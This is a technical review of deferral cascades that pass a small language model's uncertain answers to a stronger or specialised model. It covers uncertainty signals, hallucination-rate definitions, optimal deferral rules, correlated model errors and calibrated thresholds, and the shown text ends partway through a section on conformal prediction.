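# Deferring uncertain language-model answers to stronger or specialised models to reduce hallucination

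## How deferral works and how hallucination is counted

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution learned in training. Its answer to a factual question can be fluent but false, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

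In deferral, a first model, usually small and cheap, answers every question. When its answer seems likely to be wrong, the system passes the question, or the doubtful part of the answer, to a larger or more specialised target model. Some papers call this escalation. The deferral rate is the share of questions that the system passes on. Whether deferral reduces the number of false answers depends on how well the system detects the first model's errors and how well the target model handles the questions it receives, which tend to be the hard ones.

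### One question through a cascade

The cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutated protein, KRAS G12C. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that, when asked for this target with identical instructions, sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation.

Suppose a first model answers this question with "KRAS G12D". The system then computes an uncertainty signal, a number derived from the first model that should be high when the answer is wrong and low when it is right. It compares that number with a threshold the designer set beforehand. If the signal is below the threshold, the system accepts the answer and the user gets a wrong answer. If the signal is above it, the system sends the question to the target model and delivers that model's answer instead. If the target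 model answers "KRAS G12C", deferral has removed one hallucination. If it also answers "KRAS G12D", the system has run two models and delivered the same error.

A system of this design is a cascade. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, writes the rule for any number of models. For two models, with s(x) as the first model's confidence on question x and τ as the threshold, it comes to this:

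output(x) = first model's answer if s(x) ≥ τ, target model's answer if s(x) < τ

Confidence is the opposite of uncertainty, so some papers defer when the score is low and others when it is high. Raising τ in this formula raises the deferral rate. The rate can range from zero, where the first model answers every question, to one, where the target model answers every question and every call to the first model is wasted. If the two models cost c₁ and c₂ per question and r is the deferral rate, the average cost is c₁ + r·c₂. The basic design does not check the final model's answer, and in Bouchard's definition that model always returns its response.

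### Routing, abstention, retrieval and human review

Pre-generation routing also chooses among models, but from the question alone, before any model has answered. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, survey both approaches. One router they describe, RouteLLM, estimates the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one on a given question, and was trained partly on people's votes between pairs of answers. A router generates only one answer per question, but it has less information to decide with, since the wording of the sotorasib question gives little indication that a particular small model's answers vary between two mutations. Authors use "routing" and "cascade" inconsistently. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, study a system that samples the small model's answers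 before deciding, which makes it a cascade despite the title.

Abstention means that the system declines to answer or says it does not know. It removes falsehoods more reliably than deferral, because an abstention cannot be false, but it leaves the user without an answer. A cascade can combine deferral and abstention. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a sequence of a small model, a large model and a human expert. A threshold on confidence (the estimated probability that the answer is right) determines whether the large model writes a new answer. Separate thresholds on uncertainty (the spread of that estimate) determine whether the models abstain and pass the question to the expert. Fanconi and van der Schaar tune the thresholds to minimise the probability of a delivered error plus separately weighted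 terms for the expected cost and the probability of abstaining.

Figures for handing questions to a person are not comparable with figures for handing them to a second model. *HARISSA* (2026), a method for language models that run locally, sends the least certain answers to a person. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, handing over 8.7% of questions removed 32% of the wrong answers that the system would otherwise have delivered, nearly four times as many as handing over a random 8.7% would have removed. That count treats every question handed over as no longer wrong. A second model would answer some of those questions wrongly, so the reduction would be smaller.

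Retrieval searches a collection of documents and places relevant passages next to the question, whereas deferral passes the question to a different model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes retrieval as grounding answers in pre-approved sources without altering the model's weights. Designers can combine the two methods. If the target model has a search tool and the first model doesn't, part of any improvement comes from the search.

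### The uncertainty signals and what they cost

The signal that needs the least extra computation comes from the token probabilities, which the first model computes anyway. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "KRAS G12D" took three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product would be 0.216. Longer answers have smaller products whether or not they are true, so researchers often average the logarithms instead, which here corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this length normalisation has some empirical success but little theory behind it. Other variants use only the lowest token probability, 0.3 in the example, or the gap between the likeliest token and the runner-up. Bouchard tests five scores of this family, all computed from the same call that generates the answer. But these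 scores mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing, because the model divides probability between wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" even though they are the same answer.

Repeated sampling estimates a model's uncertainty using only its outputs. The system asks the first model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures how much the answers agree. One simple score is the share of answers that match the most common one. Exact matching works for numbers and option letters but is unreliable for sentences, because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

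Semantic entropy deals with that by comparing meanings. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question, and one more at a low randomness setting, which they treat as the model's actual answer. A language model then tests the sampled answers for entailment: two answers go into one group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups,

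H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

where p(g) is the probability of group g. The full method adds up the model's own probabilities for the answers in each group. A discrete version uses the share of samples that fall into the group, needs no access to token probabilities, and performs about as well.

Suppose that five samples on sotorasib fall into three groups: three answers of G12D, one of G12C, and one that names another protein altogether. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

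H = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 ≈ 1.37 bits

Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five with different meanings would give the maximum, log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, the system defers this question. Papers that use natural logarithms would report 0.95 for the same samples. Pishehvar and colleagues would report 0.59, because they divide by the maximum to make scores from different numbers of samples comparable.

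Semantic entropy misses wrong answers that a model gives consistently. A model that absorbed a common misconception in training repeats it in every sample, so its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Grouping can also cause false alarms. Asked when a television service launched, one model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

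Sampling is expensive in a way that is easy to overlook. The system must draw all k samples before it can decide anything, and it does so on every question, including those it ends up keeping. Pishehvar and colleagues count one generation by the first model as 1 and one by the target model as γ. The cascade then costs k + rγ per question and the target model alone costs γ, so the cascade is cheaper only if

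γ > k / (1 − r)

With ten samples and a deferral rate of 30%, the cascade is cheaper than the target model alone only if a call to the target model costs more than 14.3 times as much as a call to the first. A designer who wants fewer false answers and accepts the higher cost can ignore this condition. But when the condition isn't met, the cascade is justified only if it makes fewer errors than the target model alone.

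Stated confidence takes less sampling. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the model attaches a whole number out of 100 to each multiple-choice answer, and dividing by 100 gives the score. A related method shows a model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

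Fanconi and van der Schaar test this score with the small model checking its own answer and with the large model checking it. Checking with the large model costs more, but still much less than having it write a full answer, because generating text costs more than reading it. Such checks add a model call, which reduces the savings a cascade is meant to provide. For this reason, Bouchard leaves out repeated sampling, confidence stated after the answer, and separate model judges.

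A trained scorer is a small, separate program that learns from questions with known answers to predict whether the first model is right. Its input can be the text of the question and answer, the token probabilities, or the first model's internal activations. It takes little compute to run, but training it requires labelled examples, and the scorer that Farquhar and colleagues built performed worse when it was trained and tested on questions from different datasets. Bouchard also trains scorers to predict the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one. This is more useful for a cascade, because deferring a question doesn't help if the next model also gets it wrong.

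### Ranking and calibration

Researchers usually grade a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two wrong answers have entropies of 1.4 and 0.7, and three right answers have entropies of 0, 0 and 1.0, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues.

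AUROC depends only on how a confidence score ranks the answers. A score is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right, and likewise at other levels. A model that rates all its right answers at 99% and all its wrong ones at 98% has a perfect AUROC but very poor calibration. A good ranking is enough for a cascade that defers the most doubtful tenth of its questions, but one that accepts answers "at least 90% likely to be right" also needs calibration. Developers calibrate scores by fitting a correction to questions with known answers; Fanconi and van der Schaar use 100. AUROC against the first model's errors also leaves out the target model, so a signal can score well by picking out questions that neither model can answer.

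### From the reject option to language-model cascades

The idea is older than language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may refuse to classify an input. Suppose a wrong classification carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal a penalty of c. If the most likely class has probability p, the average penalty for classifying is 1 − p, so the system should classify when p is above 1 − c and refuse otherwise. With c = 0.2, the example value in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), it classifies only when it is more than 80% sure. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew out of this work, and distinguishes refusals of ambiguous inputs from refusals of inputs unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty,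 although somebody still has to decide the case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this fixed penalty with the actual error of whoever decides next, and called the result learning to defer. In their hypothetical example, a model is bad at detecting non-pigmented melanoma but the doctor it works with is even worse, so the model should decide those cases itself, however unsure it is.

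*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied cascades to commercial language models, mainly to save money. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost 150 times as much per input token as the small model GPT-J. The system works through a list of models, and a small trained scorer rates each answer between 0 and 1. In one experiment, the task was to infer the direction of the gold price from news headlines. The system accepted GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried a second cheap model, J1-L, and accepted that answer if it scored above 0.37. If neither answer scored high enough, it called GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. A cascade can be more accurate than its strongest model because cheap models are sometimes right where the expensive one is wrong. For GPT-4 and a cheap model, this happened on about 6% of the headlines. Chen and colleagues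 measured accuracy and cost, as has much of the later work on cascades.

### Two hallucination rates

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, and faithfulness errors, which involve the user's text or instructions. For short factual questions, a hallucination can be defined more narrowly as a wrong answer given instead of an admission that the model doesn't know. Even then, the count depends on how answers are marked, because an answer that doesn't match the reference word for word may be a valid alternative name for the same thing.

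Benchmarks increasingly use a language model as the marker. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a set of short factual questions with three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, add a fourth grade for partially correct answers, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partially correct, i for incorrect and a for abstentions. Two rates are in use:

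overall hallucination rate = i / (c + p + i + a)

conditional hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The overall rate is the share of all questions on which the user receives a false answer. The conditional rate excludes the questions the model got right and is the share of the rest that it answered wrongly. Jackson and colleagues call the conditional rate the "hallucination rate", and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* keeps that definition for version 1.1 of the benchmark, from October 2026.

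The overall and conditional hallucination rates can differ widely. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 80 wrong and abstains on 20 has an overall rate of 8% and a conditional rate of 80%. A target model might then correct 40 of the wrong answers and correctly answer 15 of the questions on which the first model abstained.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Overall rate | Conditional rate |
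|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 900 | 80 | 20 | 8% | 80% |
| With deferral | 955 | 40 | 5 | 4% | 89% |

Users now see half as many false answers, but the conditional rate has risen because deferral removed a larger fraction of the abstentions than of the errors. The overall rate measures a cascade's effect on its users more directly, while the conditional rate measures the model's tendency to answer when it should not. Research on abstention often divides the errors by the number of questions answered instead, which gives 80/980, or 8.2%, for the first model in the table. A system can bring this figure close to zero by answering almost nothing, so it means little without the coverage, the share of questions that the system answers.

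A model's accuracy determines its error rate only if it must answer every question and each answer is either right or wrong. If models may abstain, two with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports that on SimpleQA o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. The second model made fewer errors because it abstained on about half the questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading by accuracy rewards guessing. Wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average over abstaining.

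Jackson and colleagues propose an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), where c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained answers. But a model that abstained on every question would score 0, enough to rank fourth among the 36 models they tested.

A cascade can also raise accuracy while producing more false answers. Suppose a first model abstains on 100 questions, and the system passes them all to a target model that never abstains and gets 30 right. The system then answers 30 more questions correctly, but it also gives the user 70 false answers that the first model alone would not have given.

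## Theory: when deferral lowers the number of false answers

Every answer that a two-model cascade delivers comes from either the first model or the target model, so its false answers have two sources:

false answers after deferral = first model's false answers on accepted questions + target model's false answers on deferred questions

Deferral doesn't touch the accepted questions, so any change in the count comes from the deferred ones. A false answer disappears when the first model was wrong and the target model is right or abstains. A new one appears when the first model was right, or abstained, and the target model is wrong. Every other combination leaves the count as it was, including the one in which both models answer falsely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, call the improvements rescues and the deteriorations harms. They consider only right and wrong answers,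 but the terms extend easily to abstention:

reduction in false answers = rescues − harms

### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a first model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. The system defers the 300 most uncertain answers, 200 of which are wrong. On those 200 questions, the target model gives 80 right answers and 90 false ones, and abstains on 30. On the other 100, which the first model got right, the target model gives 92 right answers and 8 false ones.

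Deferral produces 110 rescues (80 + 30) and 8 harms, so the number of false answers falls by 102, from 400 to 298. The number of right answers rises from 600 to 672, of which 500 are answers the system accepted from the first model and 172 (80 + 92) come from the target model.

| System | Right | False | Abstained | Overall hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 600 | 400 | 0 | 40.0% |
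| Random deferral of 300 questions | 634 | 348 | 18 | 34.8% |
| Deferral of the 300 most uncertain | 672 | 298 | 30 | 29.8% |
| Target model alone | 712 | 228 | 60 | 22.8% |
| Abstention on the 300 most uncertain | 500 | 200 | 300 | 20.0% |

The target model never received 700 of the questions. The rows for random deferral and for the target model alone are based on the assumption that it would have answered these falsely at the same rates as the deferred questions, which were 45% where the first model was wrong and 8% where it was right.

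In this example, the cascade gives about a quarter fewer false answers than the first model alone. Deferring 300 questions at random would have achieved half of that reduction, because the target model is better on average. The other half comes from the uncertainty signal. The cascade gives 70 more false answers than the target model alone, but it calls the target model on only 30% of the questions. A cascade gives fewer false answers than its target model only if the first model makes fewer errors on the accepted questions than the target model would. Here the first model makes 200 errors on those questions, and the target model would have made 130.

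A perfect deferral rule would give a false answer only when both models do, which happens on 180 questions here. That is 48 fewer than the target model gives alone, because the first model answers those 48 correctly. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend calculating this margin, the oracle headroom, before testing any signal, since no signal can improve on always using the target model by more than that.

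The target model's overall hallucination rate is also a poor predictor of its rate in a cascade. It gives false answers to 22.8% of all questions, which would predict 68 false answers among the 300 deferred to it, but it gives 98 (33%). Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, describe this as adverse selection, because the first model keeps the easy questions and passes on the hard ones. They instead model how each model's confidence depends on that of the model before it, and use this to set the thresholds. For cascades of three or more models, this improved the trade-off between error and cost by 4.3% on average over a standard search for thresholds.

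### Deferral compared with abstention

Abstaining on the same 300 questions would leave 200 false answers, 98 fewer than deferral. At the same threshold, deferral never gives fewer false answers than abstention, whichever target model is used, because abstaining adds no false answers. The two give the same number only if the target model makes no errors on the questions it receives.

The case for deferral therefore depends on the right answers it adds, of which there are 172 in the example. The first model had already answered 92 of these questions correctly, but abstention discards those answers along with the errors because an imperfect signal flags many right answers too. A more lenient threshold would discard fewer, but abstention can never yield more than the first model's own 600 right answers, while the cascade yields 672.

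Whether 172 more right answers are worth 98 more false ones depends on what a false answer costs. If a false answer does λ times as much harm as a right answer does good, deferral is the better choice when

172 > 98λ, that is, when λ < 1.76

Jackson and colleagues' index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets λ at 1. The cascade scores 37.4, abstention 30 and the first model alone 20. With λ = 2, abstention scores highest. A medical service and a trivia game using the same two models could therefore reasonably make opposite choices between deferring and abstaining.

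When a cascade allows both deferral and abstention, it can make sense for the first model to abstain immediately, because deferring a question that the target model will also fail wastes a call. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) compares letting the smaller models abstain with letting only the last model do so. Allowing early abstention raised the abstention rate by 4.1% on average and lowered cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%. Some of the drop in errors would come with any rise in abstention, but the cost saving is a separate benefit.

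### The optimal deferral rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out which questions a cascade should defer. They take two fixed models and look for the rule that minimises the share of wrong answers while deferring no more than a set fraction of questions. The first step is to replace the limit on deferrals with a charge c for each one. Under mild conditions, every limit has a charge that leads to the same solution. With a charge in place of a limit, the system can decide each question separately. Let f₁(x) be the probability that the first model's answer to question x is false, and f₂(x) the same probability for the target model. Accepting the first model's answer has an expected cost of f₁(x), and deferring has an expected cost of f₂(x) + c. The best rule is therefore:

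defer question x if f₁(x) − f₂(x) > c

Jitkrittum and colleagues count wrong classifications, and neither of their models abstains. But their argument only compares two expected losses, so it also holds when a false answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states the rule more generally, as a comparison of the two models' expected losses.

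Wang and colleagues reach the same rule with a budget of k deferrals instead of a charge. If a system defers a question with a smaller expected gain than one it leaves out, swapping the two cannot make the expected result worse. Repeating such swaps leaves the k questions with the largest expected gain, which is the probability of a rescue minus the probability of a harm, or f₁(x) − f₂(x).

The first model's confidence reflects only f₁(x). Suppose the first model is 70% likely to be wrong on question A and 40% likely to be wrong on question B, while the target model is 65% and 5% likely to be wrong on them. Deferring reduces the chance of a wrong answer by 5 percentage points on A and 35 on B, so the optimal rule defers B first, but a confidence threshold defers A first because the first model is less confident on it. Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that a wrong deferral decision increases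 the expected loss in proportion to the difference between the models' error probabilities, adjusted for c, so mistakes matter little when the two options are nearly equal.

f₂(x) describes the second model, which the system has not yet called when it decides whether to defer. Calling that model on every question would remove the benefit of deferring only some of them. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a small network on questions that both models have already answered. Its input is the first model's output probabilities, and in one version it learns to predict +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. The system then defers the questions with the highest predictions.

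### When the first model's confidence is enough

A confidence threshold is optimal when sorting the questions by f₁(x) gives the same order as sorting them by f₁(x) − f₂(x). The simplest case is a target model with the same error probability on every question, such as one that is always right, because the difference then depends on f₁(x) alone. The two orders also match if the target model's error probability, f₂(x), is always half of f₁(x).

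If the target model is equally likely to err on every question, learning to defer also has the same objective as learning to abstain, apart from the size of the penalty. Madras and colleagues proved this for a next decision-maker whose loss is the same in every case. Deferring by a confidence threshold thus amounts to assuming that the target model's expected loss is the same for every question. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) reaches a similar result for cascades of any length. Simple thresholds match its optimal strategy only if the estimated cost and quality of the later models do not vary with the question.

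Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three settings in which deferring based on the first model's confidence fails, and tested them on image classifiers by measuring accuracy at each deferral rate. In one setting, the first model was a general classifier and the target was a larger, specialised network, trained on all the images from 119 dog classes and a varying share of the others. The first model's confidence does not depend on what the target was trained on, so a confidence threshold also sends the dog specialist images of other objects. When the target had trained on only 2% or 4% of the non-dog images, a rule that used both models' confidence was clearly more accurate than one that used only the first model's. When it had trained on all of them, the two rules did about equally well. Similarly, deferring a low-confidence answer about law to a model trained on medicine gains little.

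Deferring low-confidence answers also helps less when labels are noisy. If the recorded answers for some classes are random, every model is right on them only by chance. The first model has low confidence on these classes, so the system defers them to a model that can do no better. For factual questions, the closest equivalents are questions with a wrong reference answer and questions with no settled answer.

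Confidence also fails when the questions in use differ from those in training. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained both networks on data in which some classes were rare, then tested them on data in which all classes were equally common. The larger network did better on the rare classes. The trained predictor learned to defer examples from those classes, while plain confidence, which was based on the unbalanced training data, was worse at predicting where the larger network would help.

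The trained predictor did better than confidence in all three settings, but it is not a safe default. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the other images, its advantage was harder to predict, and the predictor overfitted. If nothing in the first model's output helps to predict the target's errors, the best estimate of f₂(x) is the target's average error rate, and the rule depends only on the first model's confidence. The derivation applies unchanged to language models, but the size of these gains does not carry over because they were measured on small image networks.

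*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) proposes a simpler check for a language-model cascade that scores educational assessments. By this check, deferral helps if the small model does worse on the decisions it defers than on those it keeps, and the large model does better than the small one on the deferred decisions. The paper measures performance with kappa, which is agreement with human scorers beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement. In all three model families tested, the small model's kappa was 0.37 to 0.62 lower on the decisions it deferred than on those it kept, and the large model's kappa on the deferred decisions was 0.17 to 0.26 higher than the small model's. This is good evidence that deferral beats using the small model alone, but it doesn't establish that deferral beats sending the same number of randomly chosen decisions to the large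 model. That would require the large model's advantage to be greater on the deferred decisions than on the rest.

### Why a signal with a high AUROC can add little

Bouchard derives an exact formula for the gain over random deferral. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of questions that the first model and the target model get right. Let AUROC₁ be the signal's AUROC for the first model's errors, and AUROC₂ the AUROC of the same signal, still computed from the first model, for the target model's errors. For two models, the gain in accuracy over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates from 0 to 1, is

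average gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

The proof is short. Give each question a rank u between 0 and 1, from the least confident to the most confident. At deferral rate t, the system defers the questions with u below t, while random deferral passes on each question with probability t. The difference in accuracy between them is the average of

(target right − first right) × (deferred − t)

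where "right" and "deferred" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Averaging over all values of t turns the second factor into ½ − u. What remains is the covariance between u and the first model's correctness, minus the covariance between u and the target model's correctness. For a yes-or-no outcome, the covariance with u is a(1 − a) times the difference in average rank between right and wrong answers, and that difference is AUROC − ½.

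The proof also holds if the outcome is "not false", which includes abstentions, instead of "right". The formula then gives the average reduction in the overall hallucination rate compared with random deferral.

Suppose the first model is right on 60% of questions, the target model is right on 80%, and AUROC₁ is 0.80. If AUROC₂ is 0.60, the average gain is 0.24 × 0.30 − 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. If AUROC₂ is 0.80, the gain falls to 2.4 points. The signal is equally good at finding the first model's errors in both cases, but in the second it is also good at finding questions that the target model gets wrong.

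The gain can be negative. On very hard questions, a weak first model might be right 5% of the time and the target model 40%. With an AUROC₁ of 0.90 and an AUROC₂ of 0.60, the average gain is 0.0475 × 0.40 − 0.24 × 0.10 = −0.005, so deferring at random would do slightly better despite the high AUROC₁. This happens because a₁(1 − a₁) is small when the first model is nearly always wrong, as there are few right answers to separate from the errors. In Bouchard's simulations on SimpleQA, a signal with an AUROC of 0.90 likewise did worse than random deferral once it tracked difficulty that the models shared.

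Shared difficulty raises AUROC₂ because both models tend to get the same questions wrong. Pishehvar and colleagues divide questions into easy ones that both models get right, medium ones that only the target model gets right, and hard ones that neither gets right. Deferral helps only with the medium ones. With 600 easy, 200 medium and 200 hard questions, the first model is wrong on the 400 medium and hard ones, so any signal that ranks these ahead of the easy ones has a perfect AUROC₁ of 1. The signal's usefulness then depends on how it orders those 400.

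| Order of deferral | AUROC₁ | AUROC₂ | Errors removed by the first 200 deferrals | Average gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, then medium, then easy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 points |
| Medium and hard mixed, then easy | 1 | 0.875 | 100 | 6 points |
| Medium, then hard, then easy | 1 | 0.75 | 200 | 8 points |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 0 |

When a signal ranks questions purely by difficulty, the first 200 questions deferred are ones that the target model also gets wrong, so deferring them removes no errors. Deferring 200 questions at random would remove 40. After 400 deferrals, the difficulty signal has removed all 200 errors that the target model can correct, while random deferral would have removed 80. The formula averages over every deferral rate, so it can hide a poor result at the rate a system uses. It also compares policies that defer equally often, but their costs can differ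 if some questions need longer answers than others.

### Errors that language models share

How much deferral can achieve depends on how often the target model is wrong on the questions that the first model gets wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of questions that both get wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

In the 1,000-question example, the first model is wrong on 40% of questions and the target model on 22.8%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 91 questions. They are both wrong on 180, a correlation of 0.43, so the target model is wrong on 45% of the questions the first model gets wrong.

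Real models show correlations of about this size. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.46 between pairs of 15 current models on a mix of easier benchmarks, and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. Chen also points out that if a system always returns one of its models' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all the models get wrong. Similarly, no deferral rule can remove a false answer if every available model gives one, so the share of such questions sets a floor on the rate of false answers. A target model that abstains on some of these questions lowers the floor.

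In a larger test, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. That figure is based on only 17 problems (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The rate was 7.9% for programming tasks and 12.7% for graduate-level science questions that Chen had rewritten from multiple choice to free response. Chen attributes the effect to the format, not the subject. For any two of the models, the share of problems that both fail must be at least as high. A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick the right option anyway, so multiple-choice tests can overstate how many errors a target model would correct in free text.

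A low β leaves room for improvement, but a system still has to pick the right model to benefit. On the easier benchmarks, the best single model was right on 92.3% of questions, and choosing perfectly among the 15 models would have raised this to 96.7%. Chen tried four routers that chose a model from the question alone. The best router was right on 90.6% of held-out questions and the best single model on 90.1% of them, a difference well within the margin of error. A cascade can also use the first model's answer, but it too has to recognise which model is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a wider gap. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and a majority vote on only 84.3%.

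Few studies directly measure how much models' hallucinations overlap. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark for hallucination, compares which questions each pair of models hallucinates on. The overlap was 69.8% for two Qwen models of different sizes and 65.8% for two DeepSeek models, but often below 35% between GPT-5 and the others. Passing questions from a small Qwen model to a large one would therefore leave many hallucinations in place. The low figures for GPT-5 are harder to interpret, because a model that hallucinates on fewer questions has fewer to share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) explains how to correct for this kind of effect. If two models have independent errors and accuracies a₁ and a₂, they are both right or both wrong on a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of questions, or 82% if each is 90% accurate. Only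 agreement above that level indicates that their errors are related.

Whether deferral helps also depends on the kind of error. Language models that write code in the programming language Rust sometimes refer to components that do not exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) finds that 55% of the hallucinations involving modules occurred in more than one model, compared with 25% of the others. It attributes the module errors to gaps in training data that the models share, and suggests that the others depend more on the context and the particular model. If so, a second general-purpose model will correct errors specific to the first model more often than errors caused by shared gaps in training data.

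Choosing a target model from another developer may reduce the overlap in errors, but the evidence is mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two models on the same item had an average correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not clearly more alike within model families than across them. Faulty reference answers can also make errors correlate, because they make every model look wrong on the same item. They seem to explain little of the correlation here, since 5.5% of the items had suspect answers and removing them changed the models' shared error by about 5%.

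In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice results from 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. The rate was higher for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when these came from different companies. The rate doesn't show how many errors deferral would remove, because when both models are wrong, the final answer is false whether or not their answers match. It matters for a system that treats agreement between the two models as confirmation, because when both are wrong, the target model will often repeat the first model's mistake.

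If the target model abstained, some of these shared errors would become rescues. Abstaining would be especially useful for questions about things that do not exist, where every substantive answer is false. *Shared Imagination* (2024) had one model invent multiple-choice questions about imaginary concepts and another answer them in a separate session. The answering models seldom refused, and they chose the option the first model marked as correct more often than the 25% expected by chance.

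## Theory: thresholds that guarantee an error rate

A designer who wants at most 5% false answers needs a threshold on a confidence score that meets that target. Designers usually try several thresholds on questions with known answers and keep one whose error rate looks acceptable. This trial can mislead even if later questions are of the same kind. If 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong in the trial, the true error rate could still be 10%. Choosing the best of many thresholds makes this worse, because the best result is partly due to luck. Hou, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*, chose among 500 pairs of thresholds with a limit of 30% wrong answers. Pairs tuned on ten questions gave about 40% wrong answers, and ordinary tuning needed more than 200 questions to stay within the limit.

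A threshold that works on one kind of question can also fail on another. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* set thresholds for five models on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, so that at most 20% of accepted answers would be wrong. With the same thresholds on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, between 21% and 51% of accepted answers were wrong. Recalibrating the scores for each task lowered Gemma 3 12B's error rate from 33% to 21%, mainly by rejecting two thirds of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B's stayed at about 50%, because calibration does not improve how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

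### Prediction sets

Statistical methods start from an error limit and compute the threshold from a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers that the designer holds back for this purpose. One such method, conformal prediction, gives each question a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability. It assumes only that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely.

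Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, use the size of this set to decide when to defer. The designer first picks α, the permitted chance that a set misses the right answer. The system then samples a model 16 times on each question and scores every possible answer:

score = 1 − (number of samples that gave this answer) / 16

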